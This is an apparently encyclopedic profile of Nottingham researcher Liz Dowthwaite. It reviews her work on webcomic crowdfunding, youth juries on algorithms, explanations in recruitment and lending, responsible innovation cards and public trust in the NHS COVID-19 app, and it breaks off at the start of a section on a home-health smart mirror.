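# Liz Dowthwaite: research on trust, algorithms and human values at the University of Nottingham

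## Career, doctoral research and current role

Liz Dowthwaite is a Senior Research Fellow in computer science at the University of Nottingham, in England. Her background is in psychology and human factors, the study of how people work with machines and systems. She studies what motivates people to take part in things online and how technology affects their wellbeing. *Dr. Liz Dowthwaite*, a profile on the website of RAi UK, a programme that funds her work, also lists an interest in how autonomous systems can enhance or undermine human autonomy. These systems act or decide with limited human direction, and range from automated phone alerts to household robots.

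She has spent most of her career at Horizon Digital Economy Research, a multidisciplinary institute that Nottingham led from 2009. Its researchers studied what happens to people and their personal data as business and daily life move online. Horizon's Centre for Doctoral Training admitted PhD students in yearly cohorts and taught them across disciplines. More than 190 have graduated, according to Horizon's *Digital Economy Research A Celebration of 15 Years* (2025).

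Two national programmes, the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) and Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), came later. The Hub was a publicly funded research programme on autonomous systems that people can justifiably trust. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)* (2022), a paper on how to teach the subject, names the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council as the Hub's funder. RAi UK, which has taken over some of the Hub's unfinished work, supports research on designing, evaluating, regulating and operating AI for public benefit.

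Horizon's third and last grant of its own, worth about £4.1 million, ran from December 2020 to 7 December 2025. Design Informatics' *Horizon 3.0* gives an earlier end date, July 2025. Some of the work has moved to RAi UK and some to Responsible Digital Futures, a research group in Nottingham's School of Computer Science under Bernd Stahl. The doctoral centre is still running, and its final intake should graduate in 2029. In June 2026 it was still publishing news of its alumni, and Horizon CDT's *From Museums to AI* (2026) covers one who now teaches and does research in Stahl's group.

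The names of these programmes use terms that are easily confused. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, or on the organisation behind it, while trustworthiness means the qualities that would justify that reliance. A person can trust a system that lacks these qualities or refuse to use one that has them. For example, a patient trusts a pharmacy app that automatically reorders a repeat prescription when they stop counting tablets and leave the job to the app. The qualities that would make the app and the pharmacy trustworthy include ordering the right dose in time, keeping the patient's record private and warning the patient when an order fails.

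Control matters here as well as reliability. *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2022) draws on European guidelines that call for human oversight so that AI systems do not undermine human autonomy. On that view, the prescription app should let the patient stop an order.

Responsible innovation, also called responsible research and innovation (RRI), is the practice of anticipating the effects of one's research, reflecting on them, involving the people affected and acting on what one learns. For example, the app's developers would consider before launch what happens to someone who loses their phone, ask patients and pharmacists about it, and change the design if the answers were bad. Dowthwaite was on the team for hoRRIzon, a series of projects at Horizon on how its own researchers put RRI into practice.

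### From doctoral student to research fellow

Dowthwaite joined the doctoral centre in its 2012 cohort. Robert Houghton, Alexa Spence and Richard Mortier supervised her. She was also affiliated with CREATe, a research centre on copyright and the creative economy, and signed a post on its blog as a doctoral researcher at both centres. Through CREATe, she got opportunities to speak at conferences and contacts for an internship at another institution.

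She submitted her thesis, *Crowdfunding Webcomics* (2017), in September 2017. She had already moved towards algorithms by then, publishing a paper in June with colleagues on UnBias, a project about bias in online systems. She passed her viva, the oral examination, in January 2018, according to Horizon CDT's *Congratulations to Liz Dowthwaite* (2018), and deposited the final version, *Crowdfunding webcomics* (2018), in the university's repository that July.

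UnBias led to ReEnTrust, a project on rebuilding trust in online services, and then to projects at Horizon and the TAS Hub. By July 2024 the University of Nottingham listed her as a Senior Research Fellow.

### Why readers pay for free comics

Dowthwaite's thesis defines a webcomic as a comic that an independent creator first posts online for free. Randall Munroe's *xkcd* is a famous example. Creators who make a living from webcomics earn their money through advertising, printed books, T-shirts, original art and donations. Advertising income was falling as readers installed ad-blockers, and attempts to charge for the strips had mostly failed. Crowdfunding, in which many people each contribute a small sum, was doing much better. So Dowthwaite asked why readers would pay the creator of a comic they can read for free.

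Dowthwaite's thesis lists five studies. In *Monetising Free Content*, written for CREATe, she counts six, apparently because she treats her analyses of two crowdfunding sites as separate studies.

She first studied how the webcomics trade works, using an online questionnaire that drew 209 usable responses, 92 of them from creators. Four in five respondents had bought merchandise from a webcomic, subscribed to one or donated to one, but only 6.5% of the creators thought they made a living wage from theirs. She then interviewed eleven creators, nearly all at their own stalls at Thought Bubble, a British comics festival, in 2013. They saw building and keeping a social media following as part of the job. A short second questionnaire, on crowdfunding, produced a first list of reasons for giving: supporting the community, being a fan, having the money, and wanting the rewards.

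The next step was to scrape data, using software to copy figures in bulk from public web pages. An early summary of the project, *The roles of community, altruism, and reciprocity in crowdfunding in the creative industries*, refers to more than 5,000 webcomics and comics campaigns. The thesis analyses far fewer: 292 from Kickstarter's webcomics section, 188 from Patreon, and another 109 from Kickstarter that Dowthwaite used only to examine rewards and goals.

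A Kickstarter creator sets a target for one project, usually a printed book, and collects nothing unless pledges reach that target. On Patreon, backers make recurring payments, most often monthly, and the creator keeps whatever comes in.

About 57% of webcomic campaigns on Kickstarter hit their target, against roughly 36% of campaigns across the whole site. Campaigns to print a book succeeded 83% of the time, but campaigns to start a new webcomic succeeded only 21% of the time. Dowthwaite suggests that backers expect a comic to run for years before its creator asks for money, and that they doubt an unknown artist will deliver. The scraped data cannot separate these explanations, but under either one, an existing readership seems to be most of what a campaign needs to succeed.

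Even a successful Kickstarter doesn't provide a wage, because most of the money goes on making and posting what people paid for. Patreon gives creators a regular income, but usually a small one. About 87% of creators there took less than $1,000 per payment, and about three quarters charged monthly, hence the thesis's summary that Patreon income rarely exceeded $1,000 a month. Only four of the 188 creators took more than $5,000 per payment. For those who charged weekly or monthly, the median income was $3,162 a year, assuming pledges held steady. Most of these figures come from a single day in December 2014, when Patreon was still young.

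Dowthwaite had to ask the backers about their motives. In the summer of 2015 she wrote to 209 creators and asked them to pass a questionnaire on to the people who had funded them. She received 601 usable responses, each about a single campaign. The table shows those answers beside figures from the scrape.

| | Kickstarter | Patreon |
|---|---|---|
| Median amount raised | $8,334 per successful campaign | $222 per payment |
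| Median number of backers | 196 (successful campaigns) | about 45 |
| Median pledge | $44.98 (successful campaigns) | $4.26 |
| Backers who gave being a fan as a reason | 63% | 84% |
| Backers who gave supporting the community | 27% | 44% |
| Backers who gave the rewards | 46% | 13% |
| Backers who claimed no reward at all | 0.5% | 22% |

Fandom was the main reason people gave money on both Kickstarter and Patreon, but they decided how much to give differently. When asked how they chose an amount, 89% of Kickstarter backers mentioned the rewards, and many had pledged the minimum that would get them the item they wanted. On Patreon, the most common answer was what they could afford. A third of the Kickstarter backers had pledged after the campaign reached its target, when it would have gone ahead without them. Backing a Kickstarter project this way looks a lot like shopping, and Dowthwaite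 notes that people often use the site as a pre-order system.

Dowthwaite describes the contrast using terms from the psychology of reciprocity. In direct reciprocity, a person who gives gets something back. In generalised reciprocity, help passes around a group, and people give because the group has been good to them or because they want it to last. She concludes that Kickstarter leans towards direct reciprocity and Patreon towards generalised reciprocity.

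The answers fit this fairly well, though few backers thought of themselves as repaying a particular favour. The direct exchange on Kickstarter is money for a book. Dowthwaite grouped the reasons statistically, by which answers tended to go together. Statements about past favours, such as the creator having helped the backer before, formed their own group and won very little agreement, averaging 1.9 out of 7 on Kickstarter and 2.4 on Patreon. "I feel that I owe the creator something" was grouped with the statements about supporting the community.

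Dowthwaite writes in the abstract that Patreon backers are neither more nor less altruistic than Kickstarter backers, but Patreon backers scored significantly higher on the questionnaire's scale of pure altruism, which measures giving for the other person's sake. No direct measure of altruism was related to how much people gave on either site, so whatever the scale measures does not seem to determine the size of the pledge.

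She also looked for "crowding out", the idea that a reward can weaken someone's desire to help for its own sake. She saw no sign of it. Backers wanted to help and wanted the book, and neither wish seemed to weaken the other. But everyone in the survey had already paid, so it would have missed anyone put off by the rewards. Dowthwaite accepts that she could not study the effect in depth, and suggests an experiment that varies the incentives, along with research on fans who never pay.

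That gap limits the main finding too. The thesis shows why paying fans say they paid, but it cannot show how they differ from the much larger number of readers who enjoy the same comic without paying. The research also did not assign backers to a site, so a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether Patreon brings out a more communal spirit or communal people prefer Patreon.

The sample is also skewed, because some creators declined to pass the questionnaire on. They did not want to ask their readers for another favour, which is decent evidence that they see goodwill as something they can use up. Only about 172 responses concerned Patreon. Several measures also violated the assumptions of the statistical tests, and Dowthwaite says the results should be treated as indicative, not conclusive. However, the median pledges that people reported ($35.50 on Kickstarter and $5 on Patreon) are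 close to those in the scraped data, so the respondents were ordinary backers at least in how much they spent.

### Artists and copyright

The 11 festival interviews also covered copyright, the part of the doctorate closest to CREATe's interests. Artists who give work away need people to share it, but their names can be lost each time it is shared. Most of the 11 knew that the law protected them and put a copyright notice on their sites. Only two used Creative Commons licences, which are standard terms setting out the uses a creator allows. Several others found the licences confusing or saw no use for them.

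All of the artists had stories about their own or a colleague's work being misused, from T-shirt designs sold in other people's shops to comic pages printed on suit cloth in China. Most were not in a position to go to court. They were relaxed about copying itself and cared far more about being credited. One recalled a print that got about 400 likes when he posted it and about 40,000 when others shared it without his name or a link to where people could buy it, though even he could shrug this off. Artists who already made a living tended to see uncredited sharing by young fans as harmless, or even as free advertising, while those still looking for an audience resented the lost publicity. The artists were quicker to anger when a company was responsible.

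Dowthwaite concluded that artists see copyright as neither especially relevant nor effective in their field, and that they tolerate some violations as part of publishing free comics online. Any help they got came mainly from readers and fellow artists, who complained publicly on their behalf. The study covered eleven people, most of them British and all on the exhibitor list of one festival, so it can't establish how common these views are, but it does show how a legal right can be of little practical use to its holder.

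*Fame or function?*, which Dowthwaite wrote with Houghton and Mortier, drew on her early doctoral studies to examine how artists choose where to post. Researchers tended to study either the design of a social network or the behaviour of its users, and the three argued that a site's functions affect and restrict how users can interact. The interviews supported this, as the artists used Twitter for links and conversation, Tumblr for sketches and Facebook for announcing events.

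### Current role

As of July 2026, RAi UK lists Dowthwaite as deputy chair of its board for early-career researchers and as principal investigator of ART-I, a project that asks for stories about AI. She also co-chaired the Second International Symposium on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, which was part of a partnership between the TAS Hub and Good Systems, a research programme in the United States.

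Outside AI, she edits for the journal *Citizen Science: Theory and Practice*, which covers research that members of the public help carry out. She is on the advisory board of CROPS, a European Union project to spread citizen science across Europe. At Nottingham, she is on the management boards of the doctoral centre where she trained and of a programme on mass participation in mental health research.

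In July 2024, the University of Nottingham said that she taught a module on enabling technologies for the doctoral centre and a two-day course on experimental design for engineers. She also ran a yearly ethical hackathon, a short, intensive event at which student teams design or build something. Earlier, she had supported courses in ergonomics and human performance. The doctoral centre has since admitted its last cohort, so some of this may have changed. In July 2026, she was supervising five doctoral students, all on interdisciplinary technology projects, and three more had finished.

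## Young people, algorithms and responsible innovation methods

Dowthwaite moved from webcomics to algorithms through UnBias, a project that studied how people experience online services that choose what to show them. The algorithms behind search engines and news feeds rank and filter material using data about the user. The researchers wanted to know when this produces biased or unfair results, and to write recommendations and teaching materials that would make such systems fairer. UnBias (2018), a summary of the project's findings, lists groups at the universities of Nottingham, Oxford and Edinburgh. They worked with Proboscis, a creative studio, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded the project through its programme on trust, identity, privacy and security.

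The same programme funded ReEnTrust (Rebuilding and Enhancing Trust in Algorithms), which involved researchers from the same three universities. Marina Jirotka, professor of human centred computing at Oxford, led the project. In December 2020 the team briefed the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics, according to Horizon's *Impact Highlights*.

Jirotka had also worked on UnBias, as had several others with whom Dowthwaite still publishes. Those at Nottingham included Elvira Perez Vallejos, now professor of digital technology for mental health; Virginia Portillo, who studies how the public experiences automated decisions; and Ansgar Koene, who later gave the accountancy firm Ernst & Young as a second affiliation. Helena Webb was at Oxford and has since moved to Horizon.

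Dowthwaite was one of seven people on Nottingham's UnBias team. She is fourth of five authors on its 2017 paper about young people and second of eight on the 2024 one. According to the later paper's contribution statement, she helped conceive the study, design its methods, carry it out and analyse the data. Portillo and Koene wrote the first draft, and Perez Vallejos, Koene and Jirotka obtained the funding.

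### Inside a youth jury

A youth jury is a facilitated session in which young people discuss a digital issue and recommend what to do about it. *A call to action* (2024), by Portillo, Dowthwaite and colleagues, reports on 25 youth juries held in two waves with 260 participants. The team recruited through newsletters and emails to schools in the English Midlands. Each two-hour session had about ten participants. The paper gives the participants' ages as 13 to 17, though the first wave ranged from 12 to 23, with four participants aged 18 or over.

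In the second wave, a session began with a questionnaire on what participants knew and thought about the internet. Participants then stuck website logos on a sheet of paper to map what they did online. The facilitator introduced algorithms using a covered box with a slot for data, so nobody could see what happened to the data inside.

Participants were next given a set of cards, each naming a type of data that a service might collect, and a worksheet on filter bubbles. A filter bubble forms when a service shows people only what they already like or agree with. The group then discussed real and invented cases of online bias and argued about who was to blame and who should put things right. The facilitator went back to the box and asked what sort of transparency would be useful. Participants looked at a flowchart, some computer code and an equation that Facebook had used to explain its news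 feed. At the end, they made their recommendations, completed a second questionnaire and received a shopping voucher.

The teenagers' remarks were turned into recommendations in several steps. An outside company transcribed 50 hours of recordings. One researcher labelled passages in all the transcripts by topic and grouped the labels into themes. Three others each labelled three transcripts independently, with only minor differences. The participants' written recommendations went through the same process. One juror said it was useless to be given an algorithm without being told why it did what it did. This and similar remarks became a demand that companies explain why their systems reach a conclusion.

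Some jurors from the first wave volunteered for an advisory group that helped design the activities for the second. The group later reviewed UnBias' *Youth Juries* (2018), a report written for the participants.

### What the jurors wanted

Perez Vallejos, Koene and colleagues (2017) reported preliminary results from the juries in *Young people's policy recommendations on algorithm fairness*. The young people wanted to know more about algorithms and to have more transparency, more options and more control over how algorithms use their data.

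Across the full set of juries, four in five participants used search engines several times a day, but about 70% said they knew little or nothing about how the engines rank information. Half wanted their internet to be more personalised, while 45% agreed that websites should not influence which information people get. Some were happy to have music and films picked for them but worried about the same happening with news.

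The jurors had little enthusiasm for releasing source code. One thought that 95% of people wouldn't understand it, and another suggested, "Don't release the code, release what the code does." In the questionnaires, 84.3% wanted more control over their personal data, but only 44.8% thought that anyone would listen to young people about the internet they want. *They don't really listen to people* (2019), an earlier paper from the project by Creswick, Dowthwaite and colleagues, takes its title from a juror's complaint about not being listened to.

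Portillo and colleagues turned this into a call to action, asking companies to explain in accessible terms why a system reached a conclusion, what personal data it used and who else receives the data. They want users to have more control over their data and the content that services recommend. They think governments should make companies comply and ensure that everyone can learn how these systems work. They also call for a regulator that draws on several disciplines, which seems to be their own extension of what the jurors said.

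The juries are better evidence of what teenagers say after two hours of learning about algorithms than of what they think beforehand. The researchers put transparency on the agenda, so it is not very surprising that every jury wanted some form of it. The jurors' lack of interest in source code is more informative, because the facilitators had offered it as an option.

The paper came out in August 2024, but its evidence comes from juries held around 2017 and 2018, before the public had chatbots such as ChatGPT. The jurors talked about Facebook, Netflix and Google searches.

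UnBias gave evidence from the juries to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, which was drafting a statutory code for online services that children are likely to use. The code took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to comply. Its 15 standards include requirements for clear information, limited data collection and strong default privacy settings, which cover much of what the jurors wanted.

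The code exists because Baroness Kidron, who founded the children's rights charity 5Rights, lobbied for an amendment to the Data Protection Act 2018 that required it. Horizon's researchers also contributed, and Horizon counts the code among its policy successes. The Online Safety Act 2023 has since given internet companies a duty of care towards children.

TrustScapes, a tool that Dowthwaite described in a 2023 paper with Giles Lane of Proboscis and others, records people's views visually, whereas a jury produces transcripts that someone has to sort before a policymaker can use them. According to the abstract, in the University of Nottingham's *LIZ DOWTHWAITE's Outputs*, the tool is open-access and shows people's concerns about data protection, algorithmic bias and online safety, along with the policies they recommend. For example, a teenager who thinks a news feed hides opposing views could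 show that worry next to a request for a switch that turns the filter off. This keeps the complaint and the remedy together, though someone still has to interpret the pictures.

UnBias also found that people who all want fairness can mean quite different things by it. In two rounds of a survey, participants read about a shortage of some resource and picked the best and worst of five algorithms for sharing it out. Their choices were spread over all five. Some took fairness to mean roughly equal shares, while others wanted to make as many people as possible happy or to reward those who deserved it. They changed their minds when the scenario changed slightly. Participants found it much easier to say what was unfair than what was fair.

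### Explaining decisions about jobs and loans

ReEnTrust studied fairness in hiring. For *Understanding User Perceptions of Trustworthiness in E-recruitment Systems* (2021), Ogunniye, Legastelois and colleagues, including Dowthwaite as fourth of eight authors, built a mock recruitment site. In August 2020, 110 adults rated the recruitment sites they had used on five-point scales. They then searched the mock site for a job, read the advert and picked a suitable candidate from three fictional applicants. Three algorithms ranked the applicants by different criteria (one put job experience first and educational qualifications second), and the site explained each ranking in words. Afterwards, participants rated the mock site on the same scales.

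| Average rating out of 5 | Past recruitment sites | Mock site |
|---|---|---|
| Performs as expected | 3.71 | 3.97 |
| Has the information needed for reliable results | 3.94 | 4.11 |
| Ranks applicants fairly | 3.63 | 4.15 |
| Is open and transparent | 3.82 | 3.98 |
| Is trustworthy overall | 3.81 | 4.13 |

Every average rating rose, but the rise for transparency was not statistically significant, even though the abstract lists it among the improvements. Fairness rose most and had the weakest correlation with trust in the mock site, at 0.32, compared with 0.62 for performing as expected (1 would be a perfect correlation). About 82% agreed that the explanations increased their trust and about 23% agreed that they decreased it, so at least a few people must have agreed with both statements.

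The design cannot show that the explanations caused the change, because nobody used the mock site without them and participants were comparing a site they had just tried with their memories of others. Most participants were graduates in full-time work who already knew such sites well. Nobody had to find a mistake in a ranking, so the study measured trust in the site but did not test whether the site deserved it.

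Dowthwaite and Webb also worked on a study of loan decisions, published with a 2025 copyright date. Horizon's *Human Perceptions of Novel Visual and Non-Visual Explanations* describes focus groups in which members of the public discussed visual and non-visual explanations of loan approvals. The researchers then analysed the discussions for themes. People found the visual explanations more appealing and understood them more quickly. They wanted interactive features in both kinds, and stressed that lenders should use every available format to include everyone. These findings concern preference and ease of understanding, and people who understand an explanation quickly may still not notice that the decision was wrong.

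*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports a much larger experiment, which suggests that people may like an explanation that makes their judgement worse. The researchers asked 8,860 adults to judge five invented credit decisions, three of them wrong, and randomly gave each person one of four kinds of explanation. The most basic described the data available to the algorithm. The fullest showed which data the algorithm used, how much each item counted and the exact rule behind the decision.

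People with the basic explanation judged 82% of the decisions correctly. Those who saw the exact rule scored seven percentage points lower, but more of them felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision (about 76%, against 72%) and more thought they had enough information (about 78%, against 62%).

The difference was largest when the algorithm had ignored something important, such as an applicant's income of £280,000. About half of those with the basic explanation objected to that decision, compared with about three in ten of those who saw the rule. The researchers suggest that seeing a rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it rather than whether the rule was sensible. Alternatively, extra information may make errors harder to spot. Two of the fuller explanations helped a little when the algorithm had used a false fact about the applicant, raising detection from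 92% to about 94%.

So people can like an explanation that makes them more confident but less accurate when they judge a system. Everyone in the experiment received an explanation, so it doesn't show whether people would do better without one. It also used tables, so it doesn't show whether the visual designs in the loan study would help. Still, it is a reason for caution about the mock recruitment site, which also explained its rankings. A jobseeker who learns that experience comes first can check that the site followed this rule, but may never ask whether the rule unfairly shuts out newcomers.

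### The responsible innovation cards

The youth jury researchers had planned their study around the AREA framework (anticipate, reflect, engage, act), which is widely used for responsible innovation in the UK. But Portillo, Greenhalgh and colleagues write in *Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) Prompts and Practice Cards* (2023) that researchers often find it hard to know where, when and how to start.

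The cards in that title came from hoRRIzon, and the August 2022 version covers 18 aspects of responsible innovation. Horizon's *RRI Prompts and Practice Cards* explains that each card has a short title, prompts (questions to reflect on) and practices (things a project might do about them). A later deck on Cardographer, Nottingham's software for card decks, reduces the 18 aspects to 16, with one card for each pairing of an AREA activity with a part of the work (purpose, process, people or product).

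Suppose a team building a recruitment site picks the card that pairs anticipating with the product. Using the prompts on the top half, the team might ask who would lose out if a ranking were wrong, and whether employers would read past the first few names. The practices on the bottom half might lead it to test the ranking on applicants with career breaks, or watch recruiters use an early version. The team could then decide which to do first and return to the card whenever the design changes.

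Cardographer's *Responsible Innovation Prompts and Practice Cards* names nine people who worked on the cards, including Dowthwaite, Portillo, Perez Vallejos and Webb. According to Horizon's *Responsible Innovation Prompt and Practice cards* (2024), the BBC used the cards to develop its own toolkit, and representatives of all RAi UK's Keystone projects said they had used them to prepare their proposals. Horizon also reports that sessions with the cards changed the course of some funded projects. This evidence comes from the people who made the cards, and it shows that researchers find them worth using but not that the resulting technology is better.

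The main obstacle to responsible innovation seems to be turning principles into practice, rather than unwillingness. Both the first hoRRIzon project and *Supporting Responsible Research and Innovation within a University-based digital research programme* (2022), by Portillo, Craigon and colleagues, identify this difficulty. Perez Vallejos led the hoRRIzon project from April 2021 to March 2022, with Dowthwaite on the team. Horizon's *hoRRIzon 2.0* reports that everyone interviewed for it said that conducting research responsibly was very important to them.

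*Navigating the labyrinth of RI through a practical application* (2023) is a case study of the AREA framework in a cross-disciplinary project. Dowthwaite wrote it with ten others, and seven of the eleven also co-wrote the recruitment study.

Dowthwaite co-wrote a 2023 paper on how to assess training in responsible innovation. According to the paper, there is broad agreement that current and future researchers need this training, but much less agreement beyond that. With support from the TAS Hub, Nottingham researchers also developed EduRRI, a teaching kit built around two short stories about fictional inventions, one of them involving AI. Students discuss and criticise the stories, and Horizon recommends the format because it engages people's feelings as well as their thoughts.

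Even trained researchers have to decide whether specialists in ethics and society will do this work or whether scientists and engineers will do it on top of their own. *Implementing responsible innovation* (Stahl, Portillo and colleagues, including Dowthwaite, 2024) argues that scholars have mostly studied either single projects or whole institutions and national policy. It examines the levels in between through an attempt to build responsible innovation into a large research hub. Horizon's *HoRRIzon 3.0* likewise identifies particular benefits in supporting responsible innovation across a whole programme. A programme can keep experienced people and lend them to one project after another, which a team with a year's funding usually can't do.

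## Public trust in autonomous systems: contact tracing, home health and carbon budgets

Dowthwaite studied the NHS COVID-19 app with a group that included Joel Fischer, of Nottingham's Mixed Reality Lab, and Derek McAuley, of Horizon. The app was on millions of phones and could send users a request to stay at home for up to ten days, whereas ReEnTrust's recruitment site was a mock-up that 110 people tried once. Dowthwaite was first author on the first two of the group's three linked papers on the app and fourth of eight on the third. Fischer co-wrote all three, and McAuley the first two.

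### Why the app needed so many users

The UK government launched the app in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Phones running it exchanged random codes with nearby phones over Bluetooth, and each stored its own record of how close the other phone had been and for how long. When someone entered a positive test result in the app, other people's phones checked their records for that person's codes and, if the contact had been close and long enough, displayed a request to self-isolate. The app made this decision without human involvement, and no central database recorded who had met whom.

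By December 2020, the contact tracing app for England and Wales had 16.5 million users, or 28% of the population. Palmer, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Barriers to the Adoption of Digital Contact Tracing Apps in England*, cite modelling in which 60% of the population had to adopt the app to control the pandemic without other restrictions. The app could register a meeting only if both people were running it. If people mix at random, both will have it in only about 8% of meetings at 28% adoption, and in 36% at 60% adoption.

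The app could still do some good at that level. Wymant and colleagues estimated that it averted between 100,000 and 900,000 cases. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* (2024), a study of Twitter posts, also cites this estimate.

### Who used it

Dowthwaite, Fischer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,001 people aged 16 to 75 for *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*. Ipsos MORI recruited them from its online panel and collected the answers between 11 and 21 December 2020. Of the 963 who had heard of the app, 50.9% had it installed, 13.3% intended to download it, 27.4% did not intend to, and 8.4% had deleted it. These figures probably slightly understate uptake in England and Wales, because about a tenth of the sample lived in Scotland or Northern Ireland, which had their own apps.

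Users said their strongest reason for using the contact-tracing app was helping the NHS, followed by protecting friends and family. Among those who didn't intend to download it, 39.8% did not want anyone to track them, 30.3% doubted it would work and 27.3% distrusted the people who built it. People who had deleted the app most often said it was ineffective (34.6%). About 15% of them hadn't known how to use it, compared with 4.5% of those who didn't intend to download it.

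Many people misunderstood what the app did. Of the 699 respondents who had it, had deleted it or planned to get it, only 19.5% knew that the app alone decided to send an alert, while 54.2% thought that humans and the app decided together. Yet on average the 699 agreed that they understood how the app worked. Some of their trust may therefore have come from the mistaken belief that humans helped decide.

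The contact-tracing app had told 66 respondents to self-isolate, and 30 of them (45.5%) said they had followed the advice entirely. Of the 418 users who had received no alert, 70.6% said they would follow one entirely. Dowthwaite and colleagues conclude that people overstate their intentions. This is plausible, but the two figures come from different groups, and both depend on respondents being honest about a civic duty.

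The survey focused particularly on two groups at higher risk from the virus: people aged 65 and over, and people from Black, Asian and minority ethnic backgrounds. Older respondents were more divided over the app than younger ones. More of them did not intend to download it (34.6%, against 25.2% of those under 65), but fewer had deleted it (1.6%, against 9.0%). They were also less worried about their data and trusted the government more.

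Among ethnic minority respondents, 13.9% had deleted the app, compared with 7.4% of White respondents. Ethnic minority respondents also found it harder to use, worried more about their data and felt more strongly that they'd had no choice about downloading it. The app was still installed for 41.7% of them, compared with 50.2% of White respondents. This difference is reported as statistically significant in the paper's results section, but the two rates are described as similar in its discussion.

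This group had only 115 people. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 11.8% to 16.0% for the 13.9%, which matches the usual formula applied to the whole sample of 1,001. For 115 people, the formula gives roughly 8% to 20%. The higher deletion rate is still worth taking seriously, but its size is very uncertain.

### Trust in the app and in everyone else

Dowthwaite, Wagner and colleagues (2022) used data from the same survey in *The relationship between trust and attitudes towards the COVID-19 digital contact-tracing app*. They averaged answers to eight statements into a single trust score and examined what was associated with it. The table combines figures from the two papers, with all averages out of 5.

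| | All respondents | Have the app | Do not intend to download it | Correlation with trust in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the app (eight statements) | 3.50 | 3.89 | 2.78 | |
| Trust in the NHS | 4.11 | 4.33 | 3.72 | 0.47 |
| Trust in the local council | 3.30 | 3.51 | 2.86 | 0.51 |
| Trust in big tech companies | 3.18 | 3.42 | 2.65 | 0.50 |
| Trust in the UK government | 3.01 | 3.32 | 2.39 | 0.53 |
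| Trust in private contractors | 2.83 | 3.07 | 2.29 | 0.49 |
| Most others will download the app | 3.26 | 3.58 | 2.65 | part of the score |
| Most others will self-isolate if told | 3.29 | 3.54 | 2.80 | part of the score |

People who refused the app still trusted the NHS, whose name was on it, and trusted the government much less. But trust in the NHS and trust in the government had similar correlations with trust in the app, so the correlations don't show that the government was the cause of the problem. Almost everyone rated the NHS highly, and when ratings vary less, a correlation is harder to detect.

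The score also mixes trust in the app with trust in other people. Three of its statements concern data, three concern whether the app is reliable and trustworthy, and the last two concern whether other people will download it and follow its instructions. Someone who thought the app was excellent but expected other people to ignore it would get a middling score. Combining the two makes some sense for contact tracing, since the app is useless if other people ignore it, but it makes the score hard to interpret as an opinion of the technology.

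Trust in institutions does not explain the ethnic differences very well either. Ethnic minority respondents trusted the NHS slightly less than White respondents did (3.97 against 4.12), but they trusted tech companies (3.43 against 3.14) and contractors (3.24 against 2.78) more. Yet they deleted the app more often. Their complaints about ease of use and frustrating notifications may explain the differences better.

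### Does trust make people use the app?

Dowthwaite and colleagues write that trust "has a significant effect on whether people adopt" the app. Their survey cannot show this, because it measured trust and use at the same time. Three months of trouble-free use could have made people trust the app, and people who had rejected it had a reason to think badly of it afterwards.

The best evidence that trust preceded use of the app comes from people who intended to download it but hadn't yet. Their average trust score was 3.77, not significantly different from the users' 3.89, so experience of the app can't fully explain the users' trust. But a third factor, such as fear of the virus or political loyalty, could have produced both the trust and the intention to download. The survey did not measure income or politics, and the researchers did not adjust for age or education.

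Worry about data privacy had almost no relationship with trust in the app (a correlation of −0.18), and the paper treats this as no relationship. But the researchers put this question only to the 699 people who had the app, had deleted it or wanted it. The result therefore leaves out people who refused the app, whose most common reason was not wanting to be tracked.

The 2022 paper also draws on interviews with 12 members of the public in August 2020, before the launch. All 12 were broadly willing to download an app. They worried about data, but their greatest doubt was whether other people would do their part. "I think we're very selfish as a nation," one said. According to the abstract, negative attitudes from before the launch persisted and affected later use, but the 12 interviewees and the 1,001 survey respondents were different people, so the study could not track any individual's attitude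 over time.

In the third paper, *Understanding Trust and Changes in Use After a Year* (2022), Pepper, Reyes-Cruz and colleagues did follow up with people, interviewing nine who had completed the same questionnaire in late 2020. These nine came from the researchers' own networks, not from the Ipsos MORI panel, and eight had postgraduate degrees. Between 25 October and 5 November 2021, each answered the questions again, then saw their old answers and explained what had changed. The researchers ignored shifts of a single point on the five-point scale and added up the larger ones, which gave totals from 4 to 25 points.

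By then two of the nine had deleted the app, and one had never downloaded it. Some of the others had become less careful about checking in at venues, partly because the posters with the codes were disappearing and the news had turned to other subjects. Participants also disagreed about what counted as failure. In July 2021 the app sent more than 600,000 alerts in a single week, which newspapers called the "pingdemic". One participant took this as proof that the app was working, while others heard similar stories and concluded that it couldn't distinguish a real contact from a neighbour on the other side of a wall.

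Participants judged the organisations involved on both competence and intentions. They thought tech companies were capable but self-interested, and saw small venues, councils and the NHS as well-meaning but overstretched. They criticised the government's handling of the pandemic, and several mentioned politicians who had broken their own rules.

Two of the nine people show that someone can use the app without much trust, or trust the government and still not comply. One distrusted how organisations would handle the data but downloaded the app anyway to protect other people. Another had a favourable view of the government in both years but ignored an alert because self-isolating would have meant paying for a cancelled holiday. The household tested negative before setting off. Nine people are too few to show how common such cases are.

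Palmer and colleagues, who had no part in the Nottingham work, also heard about money and practical obstacles. In March and April 2022 they interviewed 12 professionals who had worked on the pandemic response in England, including public health experts, clinicians and digital health specialists. Eight raised a lack of trust in the app, and half wanted more openness about how it handled data. Interviewees also talked about patients with old phones, people who read little English, and workers on insecure contracts who could not afford to stay at home. They disagreed on whether the app had been a success.

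In the Nottingham survey, only 6.1% of people who refused the app said they did so to avoid being told to self-isolate. The burden of isolation may therefore matter more once an alert arrives than when people decide whether to download the app. The professionals were also describing other people's reasons, whereas the survey asked the public directly but reached only those who were online. Both studies found that distrust was a barrier, but neither shows how many more people would have used the app if they had trusted it.

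### A mirror that watches your posture

"TAS for Health at Home", a project funded by the TAS Hub, examined trust in a proposed smart mirror for people's bathrooms and bedrooms. The mirror would observe a person with a long-term condition, remind them to take their medication, guide them through exercises, suggest changes to their treatment plan and pass information to carers. *Examining the Use of Autonomous Systems for Home Health Support* (Dowthwaite, Reyes Cruz and colleagues, 2023) reports online focus groups about the idea with six people who had multiple sclerosis (MS) and 15 who had had a stroke.

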